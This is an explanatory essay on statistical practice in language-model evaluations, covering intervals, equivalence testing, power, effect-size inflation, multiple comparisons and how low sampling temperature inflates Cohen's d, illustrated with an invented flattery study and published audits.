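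A Bayesian credible interval does support the statement about probability. It combines the data with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value was before the study. Suppose the researcher believed beforehand that rewording a system prompt rarely changes flattery by more than 10 points, and expressed this as a normal distribution centred on 0 with an SD of 5. Combining this prior with the invented data, and treating the SE of 4.94 as known, gives a 95% credible interval of about −2.8 to 10.9. Given that prior, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying in this range. But a researcher with a different prior would get a different interval.

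Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, argue that the problem is not only one of wording. They imagine a lost submarine 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch in the middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. Half the time they come from opposite sides of the hatch, so the span between them is a valid 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position. But if the bubbles surface 6 metres apart, they must have come from opposite sides, and the interval certainly contains the hatch. If they surface 1 metre apart, the chance that it does is about 11%. The procedure is right half the time overall, but 50% is the wrong figure for either of these intervals once the distance between the bubbles is known. The shorter interval also looks more precise, although it comes from less informative data.

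The t interval for a difference between means has a much milder version of this problem in small samples. If the pooled SD in a study with ten outputs per condition happens to be 25% below the true SD, the interval is too short, and such intervals contain the true difference only about 88% of the time. When the SD is 25% too high, the figure is about 99%. The 95% confidence level is an average over such cases, and the researcher usually cannot tell which case applies, so an unusually narrow interval from a small study deserves some suspicion.

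One criticism of the paper is *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018), a blog post that describes the paper's authors as trying to change how psychologists analyse data. It raises the question of how likely a group of psychologists would be to discover a fundamental flaw in the interpretation of confidence intervals after 80 years. This does not answer the submarine example. It also overlooks that Morey (2014), a summary with the same title as the later paper, had credited Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory in the 1930s, with being clear about its limits.

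Perezgonzalez (2017) agrees with much of the criticism but suggests that the distinction may make no real difference when the prior is uninformative, meaning that it favours no particular values. For normal data with a shared SD, the standard uninformative prior gives a credible interval with the same limits as the t interval. A researcher who accepts that prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −2.4 and 18.4.

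That prior is hard to defend for the flattery study, however, because it makes a difference of 60 points as plausible beforehand as one of 6. Without a prior, it is safer to say that the data are compatible with differences from −2.4 to 18.4 points.

### One interval for the difference, not two to compare

Graphs often show a separate interval for each condition, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. In the invented data, the interval for the mean is 54.8 to 69.2 under system prompt A and 45.4 to 62.6 under B. These overlap, which many readers would take to mean that the conditions do not differ.

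Checking whether two means' separate confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether the means differ. It adds the two margins of error together, but the standard error (SE) of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two SEs. If both means have the same SE and the samples are large, the separate 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the means are 3.92 SEs apart, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 2.77 SEs apart.

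If the researcher had collected thirty outputs under each prompt and found the same means and SDs, the separate intervals would be 58.3 to 65.7 for A and 49.5 to 58.5 for B, which still overlap slightly. But the interval for the difference would be 2.3 to 13.7 points, which excludes zero.

If the 95% intervals for the means of two independent samples don't overlap, the reader can safely conclude that the means differ, but overlapping intervals leave the comparison unresolved. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, has a graph in which the intervals for Claude and Gemini overlap and GPT's is clearly separate. Determining whether Claude and Gemini differ would take an interval for the difference between them. When models attempt the same tasks, the researcher should calculate that interval from the differences on each task.

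*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can control their own internal representations when they receive a score as feedback. Its graphs show a 95% band for each of three kinds of feedback, but it also tests the differences between conditions directly and calculates effect sizes. Some differences were statistically significant, but they were small and did not appear consistently across models and data sets.

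### When an interval supports "no difference that matters"

Researchers sometimes want to show that two conditions are alike, for example that a cheaper model behaves like an expensive one. A p-value above 0.05 cannot show this, because a small study can miss a large difference. A confidence interval can show it if the researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the data support the claim that any difference is too small to matter.

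In Krishnamachari's example, a lightweight scheduling program is supposed to match a heavier one to within 2% on average waiting time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.1% to +1.4%, which is within the 2% margin, so the claim holds. The researcher must set the margin before seeing the data, and Krishnamachari advises basing it on something substantive, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, rather than a convenient round number.

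Many researchers use a 90% interval for this purpose. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, to check that the difference is above the lower margin and below the upper margin. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies between the two margins. A 95% interval, as in Krishnamachari's example, is stricter.

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, applied this approach to Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google language model. The model read two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had to choose one of the words. Fitch used 13 word pairs and ten wordings of the documents to measure how much the order of the documents shifted the model's choice. The shift was measured in nats, a logarithmic measure of odds in which 1 nat corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. The equivalence margin was ±0.15 nats,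 equivalent to changing the odds by a factor of about 1.16.

None of the ten wordings passed the equivalence test. In eight, the 90% interval lay entirely below −0.15, so the model favoured the first document by more than the margin. In the other two, the interval excluded zero but crossed the margin. Fitch points out that failing the test does not prove an effect is large. Two further measurements from one of the ten wordings served as checks. One was a control that should have been zero by design, and the other was the model's built-in preference for one word over the other.

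| What Fitch measured | Estimate (nats) | Interval | Compared with ±0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of document order, strongest wording | −0.884 | −1.044 to −0.735 (90%) | Larger than the margin |
| Effect of document order, weakest wording | −0.172 | −0.262 to −0.082 (90%) | Could be inside or outside |
| Control | 0.011 | −0.058 to 0.087 (95%) | Inside the margin |
| Preference for one word | 0.003 | −0.135 to 0.165 (95%) | Could be inside or outside |

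Of the four, only the control supports "no difference that matters". The word preference has an estimate closer to zero, but its interval is wider and extends just past the 0.15 margin. A 90% interval would be narrower and might fit inside the margin.

Fitch acknowledges a weakness in the control result. The study excluded word pairs with a control value beyond ±0.50, and the one pair it removed for this reason had failed in the same wording that supplied the control interval. The clean result is therefore partly due to the exclusion rule.

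The intervals are also BCa bootstrap intervals from 13 word pairs, so they are probably somewhat too narrow. This matters most for results near the ±0.15 margin. One of the eight wordings counted as beyond the margin had a 90% interval of −0.394 to −0.159. Widening it by about 13%, the usual correction for a mean of 13 observations, would move the upper limit to about −0.145, inside the margin. The control interval would still fit within the margin after a similar correction.

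In a small study, equivalence may be impossible to show whatever the data are. Suppose the flattery researcher decides that differences of up to 5 points don't matter. With ten outputs per prompt, the 90% interval extends 8.6 points on either side of the estimate, so it can't fit between −5 and 5 even if the two means are identical. With about 107 outputs per prompt, it would extend 2.5 points on either side and would fit whenever the observed difference was below 2.5 points.

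## Why is statistical significance alone not enough?

The invented flattery study found a d of 0.72 with a p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold. If the researcher had collected more outputs and found the same means and SDs, p would have been lower, because t = d × √(n/2) grows with n. With 15 outputs under each system prompt, p would be 0.057. With 16 it would be 0.049, and with 100 it would be below one in a million (t = 5.1). The result becomes significant when n goes from 15 to 16, although system prompt A produces 8 points more flattery than B in every case.

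A large enough sample can lead to the opposite mistake, because even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. If d were only 0.05, about half a point on the 100-point scale, 10,000 outputs per condition would give t = 3.5 and p = 0.0004.

| Outputs per condition | d | Raw difference | 95% interval | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 8 points | −2.4 to 18.4 | 0.12 | Not significant |
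| 16 | 0.72 | 8 points | 0.0 to 16.0 | 0.049 | Significant |
| 100 | 0.72 | 8 points | 4.9 to 11.1 | Below 0.000001 | Significant |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.55 points | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.0004 | Significant |

If differences of up to 5 points do not matter, the interval in the bottom row lies entirely inside the equivalence margin. The two prompts then differ significantly but are equivalent for practical purposes, and reporting only p = 0.0004 would leave out the equivalence. McKinney and colleagues give medical researchers the same warning about large samples.

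Both mistakes are easy to make with language models, because a program can score 10,000 responses almost for free, while a study that needs expert raters may have only ten.

Large samples can also turn small flaws in the scoring into statistically significant results. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that judge models tend to favour longer and more confident responses. If prompt A makes responses slightly longer, and the judge scores longer responses half a point higher for flattery, the result in the bottom row could come entirely from the judge's bias. Collecting more outputs would lower the p-value further without reducing that bias. Arawjo's simulations show that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for numeric scores the risk is highest when the judge and humans agree almost perfectly. Arawjo recommends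 having people score a small subset, using those scores to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the effect estimate, interval and p-value together, since the bias distorts all three.

### "Not significant" does not mean "the same"

The p-value of 0.12 did not rule out a large difference between the prompts, as the interval from −2.4 to 18.4 showed. A study's power is the probability that it gets a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. With ten outputs per condition and a true d of 0.5, power is about 18%, so about 82 of every 100 such studies would find no significant difference between two conditions that really are half an SD apart.

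Many evaluations of AI systems have power in this range or below it. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) examines audits that ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly and count the brands it recommends. Several earlier audits repeated each question five times, which gives a rank-based test a power of 0.15 to 0.19 for large effects and 0.05 to 0.10 for medium ones. A test at the 0.05 level comes out significant 5% of the time when there is no difference at all, so at the bottom of that range the audit is no more likely to find a significant result when there is a real difference than when there is none. In one subset of the data, 80% power for a large effect required 15 to 25 repetitions.

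Detecting changes in rare behaviours takes far larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a model that gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts with one that does so for 0.5%. The chance of detecting this improvement would range from 15% to 59% across eight safety test suites. HarmBench, one of the best known, has 400 prompts, so the first model would average four harmful responses and the second two, a gap that chance easily produces. A two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80% power. If a developer reports "no significant change in harmful responses" for a new model after testing it on a few hundred prompts, that is therefore weak evidence that the rate stayed the same.

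Some researchers describe such results carefully. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models (p = 0.77), with a confidence interval from roughly −0.85 to 0.70, and calls the result inconclusive. It estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 models.

A subtler version of the mistake is to treat a significant result in one study and a non-significant result in another as evidence that the two effects differ. Suppose the researcher repeats the flattery study on a second model and finds a difference of 11 points between the prompts, with p = 0.04, compared with p = 0.12 for the first model. The two effects differ by only 3 points, and if the spread is the same in both studies, the SE of that gap is √2 × 4.94, or about 7 points. The studies therefore provide no real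 evidence that the models respond differently to the prompts.

### How many outputs give 80% power?

Studies in public health usually aim for 80% power. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, explain that this requires a true effect 2.8 SEs from zero. An estimate has to be 1.96 SEs from zero to be significant, and the true effect must lie another 0.84 SEs beyond that point so that 80% of estimates clear it. The SE of a small d is roughly √(2/n), so for a true d of 0.5:

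0.5 = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.5)² = 62.7

The t distribution's heavier tails raise the required sample size slightly, to 64 outputs per condition. The requirement is 26 for a true d of 0.8 and 394 for a true d of 0.2.

Choosing the d to put into the formula is the difficult part. A pilot study is a poor source, because it is usually small, and researchers tend to follow up pilots that happened to look promising. Gelman and Carlin would take the value from earlier literature or other evidence outside the study. They also object, as many others do, to calculating power afterwards from the study's own result. In the flattery study, an observed d of 0.72 implies a power of about 33%, but that figure follows directly from d and n, so it adds no information to p = 0.12.

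### Why significant results from small studies are too large

With ten outputs per condition, t must exceed 2.10 to be significant, which requires an observed d above 2.10 / √5 = 0.94. If the true d is 0.5, 18% of studies this size will reach significance, and those studies will overestimate d by a factor of at least 1.9, and about 2.5 on average.

| Outputs per condition | Power when the true d is 0.5 | Smallest significant d | Average d among significant results |
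|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 48% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 94% | 0.28 | 0.52 |

Hedges' correction does not fix the exaggeration in the table, which comes from looking only at the studies that passed the test. The problem affects any estimate that people publish, quote or follow up because it was significant.

Gelman and Carlin call this a Type M (magnitude) error. The exaggeration ratio is the factor by which significant results overstate the true effect. They calculate that it is 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a problem below 50% power. They call a significant result that points in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. These errors become common only when power is below about 10%. With ten outputs per condition, fewer than one in a hundred significant results has the wrong sign if the true d is 0.5, but roughly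 one in four does if the true d is 0.1.

Gelman and Carlin's main example shows that even with a large sample, significant results can exaggerate an effect or get its sign wrong if the true effect is small enough. A study of 2,972 Americans reported in 2007 that 56% of the first children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Most known influences on the sex ratio shift it by a percentage point or so. Gelman and Carlin calculated that the 8-point difference had a standard error of about 3.3 points. If the true difference were 1 point, significant results from such a study would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If it were 0.1 points, they would overstate it 77-fold on average, and nearly half would have the wrong sign.

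These calculations depend on a guess about the true effect, and statisticians disagree about how useful they are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they are useful for teaching and for discussing badly run studies, but not for designing or interpreting studies. It recommends instead reporting estimates adjusted for selection and the critical effect size, which is the 0.94 in the table's first row. The critical effect size needs no such guess, and a reader who knows that nothing below 0.94 could have been significant will already be suspicious of a reported d of 1.0.

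Gelman's position is more radical. In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman admitted to not typically using these tools, because they still summarise data by statistical significance. This surprised Lakens (2025, *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*), because the 2014 paper had recommended the calculations both before and after collecting data. The arithmetic in the table is correct regardless of who is right about its use.

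### Testing many behaviours and reporting the largest

Outputs are easy to score for many behaviours, such as flattery, length, hedging and refusals. Suppose a researcher scores the same outputs on twenty behaviours and the two system prompts do not truly differ on any of them. On average, one test in twenty is significant, as Krishnamachari warns students. If the twenty scores are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With ten outputs per condition, at least one of the twenty observed values of d is above 1.0 or below −1.0 in just over half of such studies. Scores from the same outputs tend to be correlated, which makes the chance of a false positive lower than 64% but still well above 5%.

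The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so twenty tests give a threshold of 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but in a small study it makes significant results exaggerate the true effect even more. The smallest significant d rises from 0.94 to 1.57. If the true d is 0.5, power falls from 18% to about 2%, and any significant result is at least three times too large. Milder corrections exist, and Arawjo considers Bonferroni too strict when the models answered the same questions, because the comparisons are then strongly dependent.

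Ranking six models involves fifteen pairwise comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims that one model ranks above another hold up only when the analysis pairs the models' answers question by question and corrects for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for such analyses and applies it to a public comparison of models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring places in the ranking were not significant after correction.

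*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* gives three reasons for not correcting for multiple comparisons. Its main hypothesis was a single test that pooled all the models, the comparisons for individual models were exploratory, and it reports effect sizes and intervals throughout. The first reason is sound for the pooled result, a difference of 12.8 percentage points with z = 5.72, which would survive any reasonable correction. The third is weaker because reporting an interval does not undo selection. In the example with twenty behaviours, the interval around the largest difference excludes zero 64% of the time, although every true difference is zero. The study adds that five of the six models changed in the same direction. If there were no effect, five or more of six would move in a predicted direction 11% of the time, so this agreement adds only a little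 to the pooled test.

Researchers who generate their own data can do better than any correction by choosing one main measure in advance, reporting all the others, and remeasuring any that look interesting on fresh outputs. The second estimate was not selected from many results, so selection does not inflate it.

### From psychology's reforms to AI evaluation

In the 1990s some psychologists wanted journals to ban significance tests, and the American Psychological Association set up a task force on statistical inference. Its 1999 report, by Leland Wilkinson and colleagues, told authors always to give an effect size with a p-value and to provide intervals for their main outcomes, but did not recommend a ban. In a 2012 book and a 2014 article, the Australian psychologist Geoff Cumming promoted effect sizes, confidence intervals and meta-analysis as "the new statistics", though he acknowledged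 that the techniques were old. He advised researchers to avoid significance tests where they could. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values states that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and that scientific conclusions should not rest only on whether p falls below a threshold.

Recent guidance for AI research also recommends reporting more than statistical significance. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to report effect sizes with inferential statistics whenever they compare models, and to justify the number of repetitions. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a reporting standard that requires an interval for every main result. Krishnamachari recommends reporting comparisons in a fixed order, starting with the difference in natural units and ending with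 the test result. Conference rules require less. A checklist that *Rollout Cards* (2026) reproduces asks authors to confirm that they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, so a paper could satisfy it with a p-value and no interval.

Many AI evaluations do not follow this guidance. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

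Benchmark papers normally print a score for each model, so a reader can subtract to get the raw difference. Psychology papers in the 1990s often gave a p-value without an effect size, but AI papers more often give the size and omit its uncertainty. Some published error bars are also too short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found standard errors 40% to 60% too small in typical evaluation pipelines.

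### The case for keeping the test

Some statisticians see little to gain from confidence intervals, because checking whether an interval includes zero gives the same result as the significance test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the two therefore share every assumption, including that the average of the scores is roughly normally distributed, and that both become unreliable when samples are too small for this to hold. They are right, and a reader who only checks whether the interval includes zero learns nothing more than the test would show.

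A confidence interval shows the range of plausible differences, which a p-value alone does not. Two flattery studies could both have a p-value of exactly 0.05 but very different intervals. With ten outputs per prompt, the observed difference might be 10.4 points, with an interval from 0 to 20.8. With 10,000 outputs per prompt, it might be 0.3 points, with an interval from 0 to 0.6. The large study shows that any difference is negligible, while the small one is compatible with anything from no difference to a large one.

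Researchers who drop the significance test may also end up explaining differences that are only noise. With ten outputs per condition and no true difference, the observed d is above 0.5 or below −0.5 in about 28% of studies, and many readers would find an effect of that size worth explaining. Ortin gives a hypothetical example with three coding models. In a single run, model A leads by chance, solving 66% of the problems while models B and C solve 42% each. Over 100 runs, A averages 33%, B 53% and C 54%.

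The worry is justified when a paper reports one d, or a long table of them, without confidence intervals. An interval from −0.4 to 1.4 discourages overinterpretation about as well as "not significant" does, provided the researcher draws only the conclusions it supports. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds another safeguard by comparing two samples from the same model. The true difference there is zero, so any difference the analysis finds shows how large a difference noise can produce.

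The strongest argument for significance tests is that they limit flexible interpretation. A researcher who sets the threshold before seeing the data cannot later decide that an unwelcome result is "suggestive", whereas a confidence interval leaves more room for such descriptions. This protection matters most when someone must make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release. It also requires the researcher to fix the sample size and analysis in advance, which is easy to neglect when generating more outputs takes little effort. If a researcher tests after every ten outputs per condition, up to fifty, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is roughly 14% instead of 5%.

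Ortin's procedure sets a target width for the confidence interval in advance and generates outputs until the interval is that narrow or the budget runs out. For normally distributed scores, stopping at a given width favours neither condition, while stopping at a given p-value makes finding a difference more likely. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. If the flattery researcher declares in advance that only differences above 5 points matter, the half-point difference from 10,000 outputs fails the test, and generating more outputs will not change that. The 8-point difference from 100 outputs comes close to passing, since its 95% interval starts at 4.9.

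Arawjo's software, evalstats, puts intervals and effect sizes first. It still calculates p-values, because journals and conferences expect them, and corrects them for the number of comparisons. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that Arawjo based loosely on simulations, so it would report none for the ten outputs per prompt in the flattery study.

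## When is a d large, and why do language models produce such large ones?

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By these labels, the flattery study's d of 0.72 would fall between medium and large. But Cohen's 1988 book describes the labels as relative to one another and to the field and research method, and recommends them only when a researcher has no better basis for judging an effect. They became popular anyway, partly because a sample size calculation needs an expected d and researchers can always take one from the labels.

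Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, looked for a better basis for calling effects small, medium or large in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. They used GPT-4o to extract effect sizes from all 1,692 papers with statistical tests that appeared at CHI, the field's main conference, from 2019 to 2023. One researcher checked 25 of the papers by hand and found 130 relevant effect sizes. GPT-4o had extracted 86 correctly, left the minus sign off 2 and missed 42, and there were no invented values. Only 599 of the 1,692 papers contained usable effect sizes. The researchers converted these to a common scale, sorted the papers into 12 research areas, and divided the effects in each area into thirds. The median of each third became that area's typical small, medium or large effect.

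Thresholds like these show how an effect ranks among published ones, which is more informative than a label meant for all of behavioural science, but they don't show whether the effect matters. They are also inflated, because significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate effects. Ortloff and colleagues gave larger studies more weight, which reduces the inflation but can't remove it. For about a fifth of the effects, they couldn't tell whether each participant had experienced one condition or both, and the two designs produce different effect sizes from the same difference between conditions.

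### What a d of 0.72 means for single outputs

A reader can do without labels by asking how often the difference would show up in a pair of outputs. If someone draws one output at random from system prompt A and one from B, how often does the output from A score higher? Statisticians call this the probability of superiority, or the common language effect size. The difference between two random outputs has a mean of 8 points and an SD of √2 × 11.05 = 15.6 points. If scores are normally distributed, the probability that this difference is above zero is

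Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.51) = 0.70

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies less than x SDs above its mean. The invented data give the same answer without the normal assumption. Ten outputs from each prompt make 100 possible pairs. The output from A scores higher in 69 of them, the output from B scores higher in 29, and 2 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives exactly 70%.

Overlap is another way to picture d. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same SD, the two curves share 2Φ(−d/2) of their area, or about 72% here.

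| d | Cohen's label | Chance that a random output from A outscores one from B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | Small | 56% | 92% |
| 0.5 | Medium | 64% | 80% |
| 0.72 | Between medium and large | 70% | 72% |
| 0.8 | Large | 71% | 69% |
| 2.0 | Large | 92% | 32% |
| 3.6 | Large | 99.5% | 7% |

Even a "large" effect of 0.8 leaves the two sets of outputs mostly overlapping. Given one output from each prompt, someone who guessed that the more flattering one came from prompt A would be wrong 29% of the time.

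A small d can still matter a lot for extreme outputs. A researcher might mainly worry about responses that score above 80 for flattery. With normal distributions and an SD of 11.05, about 0.9% of outputs under B would exceed 80, compared with 5.2% under A. A prompt with a d of 0.2 relative to B would raise the share from 0.9% to about 1.6%. For a chatbot that answers millions of messages, that increase could be important. But these percentages depend heavily on the shape of the distribution's tails, and we can learn almost nothing about that from ten outputs.

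### How a small spread makes d large

Suppose the flattery scores had been much more consistent, with both SDs a fifth of their size. The means are still 62 and 54, but the SDs are 2 and 2.4 instead of 10 and 12. The pooled SD falls from 11.05 to 2.21, and

d = 8 / 2.21 = 3.6

On average, the model still flatters users by 8 more points under A than under B. The d is five times larger only because the outputs vary less. The larger value is correct, because the two prompts are now much easier to tell apart from their outputs. But it measures how distinct the two sets of scores are, not how much more the model flatters.

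In psychology, the SD usually comes from differences between people, such as age, mood and opinions. When a researcher sends one prompt to one model many times, almost all the variation comes from the random choice of tokens, so changing the temperature can greatly change d.

Suppose a model rates a statement under two conditions and always chooses either 4 or 5. At temperature 1, it chooses 5 with a probability of 80% under condition A and 20% under condition B. The temperature formula then gives the probabilities at other settings:

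| Temperature | Chance of a 5 under A | Chance of a 5 under B | Raw difference | SD | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0.88 | 0.24 | 3.75 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.999% | Under 0.001% | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1,024 |

The model and both prompts are the same in every row. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the raw difference from 0.6 to 1 point, but it raises d from 1.5 to over 1,000. A researcher who collected 1,000 responses per condition at temperature 0.1 would almost certainly get identical responses within each condition, so the SD would be zero and d would be undefined.

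Low temperature can also hide a difference. If 4 is a model's most likely answer under both conditions, but has a higher probability under one of them, the model answers 4 every time at temperature 0, and both the raw difference and the spread are zero.

### Human experiments repeated on models

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) encountered both problems in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. To test whether models could predict which psychology findings hold up when other researchers repeat them, they reran 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated 28 earlier studies with human participants. Four models (GPT-4o and smaller versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral) produced 1,000 responses for each set-up, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, except for GPT-4o, which went only up to 1.0.

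At the two lowest temperatures, 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effects were larger than 4.0 in one direction or the other, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in the human project exceeded 2.0, even counting the original studies. The 21.6 came from GPT-4o in an experiment on whether a company vice-president brings about a side effect intentionally. People are more likely to think so when the side effect is harmful. Two means on a seven-point scale can differ by at most 6 points, so a d of 21.6 would require a pooled SD below 0.28. The SD is that small when, for example, about 92% of responses fall on one option and 8% on the next.

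In most of the experiments, the effects shrank as the temperature rose. One experiment compared a cheap gift that is expensive for its type with a pricier gift that is cheap for its type. People tend to find the cheaper gift more generous. Qwen's effect ran in the opposite direction, and its size fell from 15.7 at temperature 0.1 to 1.8 at 0.5, 1.2 at 1.0 and 0.8 at 1.5. Each value describes Qwen at one temperature, so none of them is its single true effect size.

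Raising the temperature doesn't always prevent very large effects. At temperature 1.0, GPT-4o still had an effect of 10.4 in the side-effect experiment and one of 8.7 in the gift experiment, where the effect was in the opposite direction to the human result. Higher temperatures also produced more nonsense. At 1.5, Qwen and Mistral gave enough valid responses in only 5 of the 14 experiments.

At the other extreme, Mistral at temperature 0.1 has no effect size for nine of the experiments, nearly always because its responses varied too little to calculate one. Saynova and colleagues counted such cases as failures to reproduce the finding. That is reasonable when both conditions produced the same response, but a model that always chose 2 under one condition and always chose 6 under the other would also have no spread, despite a completely consistent difference. Averaging the remaining values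 of d leaves out both kinds of case.

Not every huge value in the study comes from low spread. In an experiment on child custody, Mistral has an effect size of −11.45 at temperature 0.5, with a p-value of 0.50. With 1,000 responses per set-up, a real d of that size would give a t statistic above 100 in magnitude and a p-value close to zero. The experiment involved a choice between two parents, and its p-value came from a different kind of test, so the published effect size probably comes from an unsuitable conversion.

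In other comparisons with people, language models often, but not always, produce inflated effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) summarises a project by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from dozens of published psychology experiments. The model's effects were often larger than the human ones, and some were significant where the original studies had found no significant effect.

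For their own experiment, Hoq and Weninger used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some participants saw only the headline, and others also saw an AI system's verdict on its accuracy. Three models then rated the same headlines while playing the part of each participant, based on a short description. After allowing for political affiliation, the verdict explained 0.3% of the variation in ratings for people, 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma and 16.8% for Llama. These correspond to d values of roughly 0.11, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.90.

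All three models ran at temperature 0, yet GPT-5.2's effect was about the same size as the human one. The ratings still varied because the descriptions and headlines differed between prompts, even though token choice was no longer random. Llama's d was about eight times the human d. The proportion of variation explained is also standardised, so it can't show how much of that gap comes from larger shifts in the ratings and how much from a smaller spread.

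### Checking whether an effect comes from low spread

A researcher can check this by comparing the raw differences and the SDs. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, an audit of six models. They told each model that it had decided to hire a candidate, gave it only the candidate's sex, and asked it to rate the candidate on a personality questionnaire. They ran each model in four languages, 400 times for a woman and 400 times for a man, at temperature 1.0.

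The largest effect came from Claude in Korean, which rated women as more emotional than men with a d of 2.04 (95% interval 1.88 to 2.21). That is about five times the d of 0.41 between women and men when Koreans rate their own personalities. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude gave women an average of 3.22 and men 2.81, a gap of 0.41 points. The d is large because the SD was only 0.2 points.

Choi and colleagues report the SD of every model in every language, so a reader can recover each raw gap by multiplying d by the SD. These are the results for Korean:

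| Model | d | SD | Raw gap (scale from 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| GPT | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Gemini | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Claude, GPT and Gemini have the largest effects whether measured by d or by raw gap, so low spread does not explain the main finding. Across all four languages, their average d was about 5.4 times that of the other three models, and their average raw gap was about 4.1 times as large. The order of the smaller effects is less reliable. DeepSeek's d is about 65% higher than HyperCLOVA X's, but their raw gaps are nearly identical. DeepSeek also has a higher d than Syn-Pro despite a slightly smaller raw gap.

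The comparison with people is weaker, because the human baselines are values of d and the human SD was probably much larger than 0.2. If the SD among Korean respondents were 0.6, for example, their d of 0.41 would be a gap of about 0.25 points, and Claude's gap would be about 1.7 times the human one instead of five times. Choi and colleagues caution that a model's ratings of a stranger and people's ratings of themselves measure different things, and they present the ratio only as a comparison of magnitudes.

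The spread is low partly because of averaging. The emotionality score is an average of 16 questionnaire items. Answers to individual items vary more, so Claude's d for these in Korean ranged only from 0.44 to 1.03. Averaging several outputs to the same prompt raises d in a similar way.

The choice of denominator also matters for the four groups of items that make up the emotionality score. The audit reports Claude's effects for these groups as 1.00 to 1.44 by its main formula and 0.53 to 0.81 by a formula labelled "pooled-SD". With equal numbers of women and men, pooling the SDs instead of averaging them can change d by a factor of at most 1.41, but these values differ by factors of 1.7 to 2.2. The lower values are consistent with dividing by the spread of answers to single items.

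### Why lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make outputs less random and results more precise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. In the tests Miller considers, which contain many different questions, scores vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because answers to the same question vary randomly. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the second source of variance but not the first.

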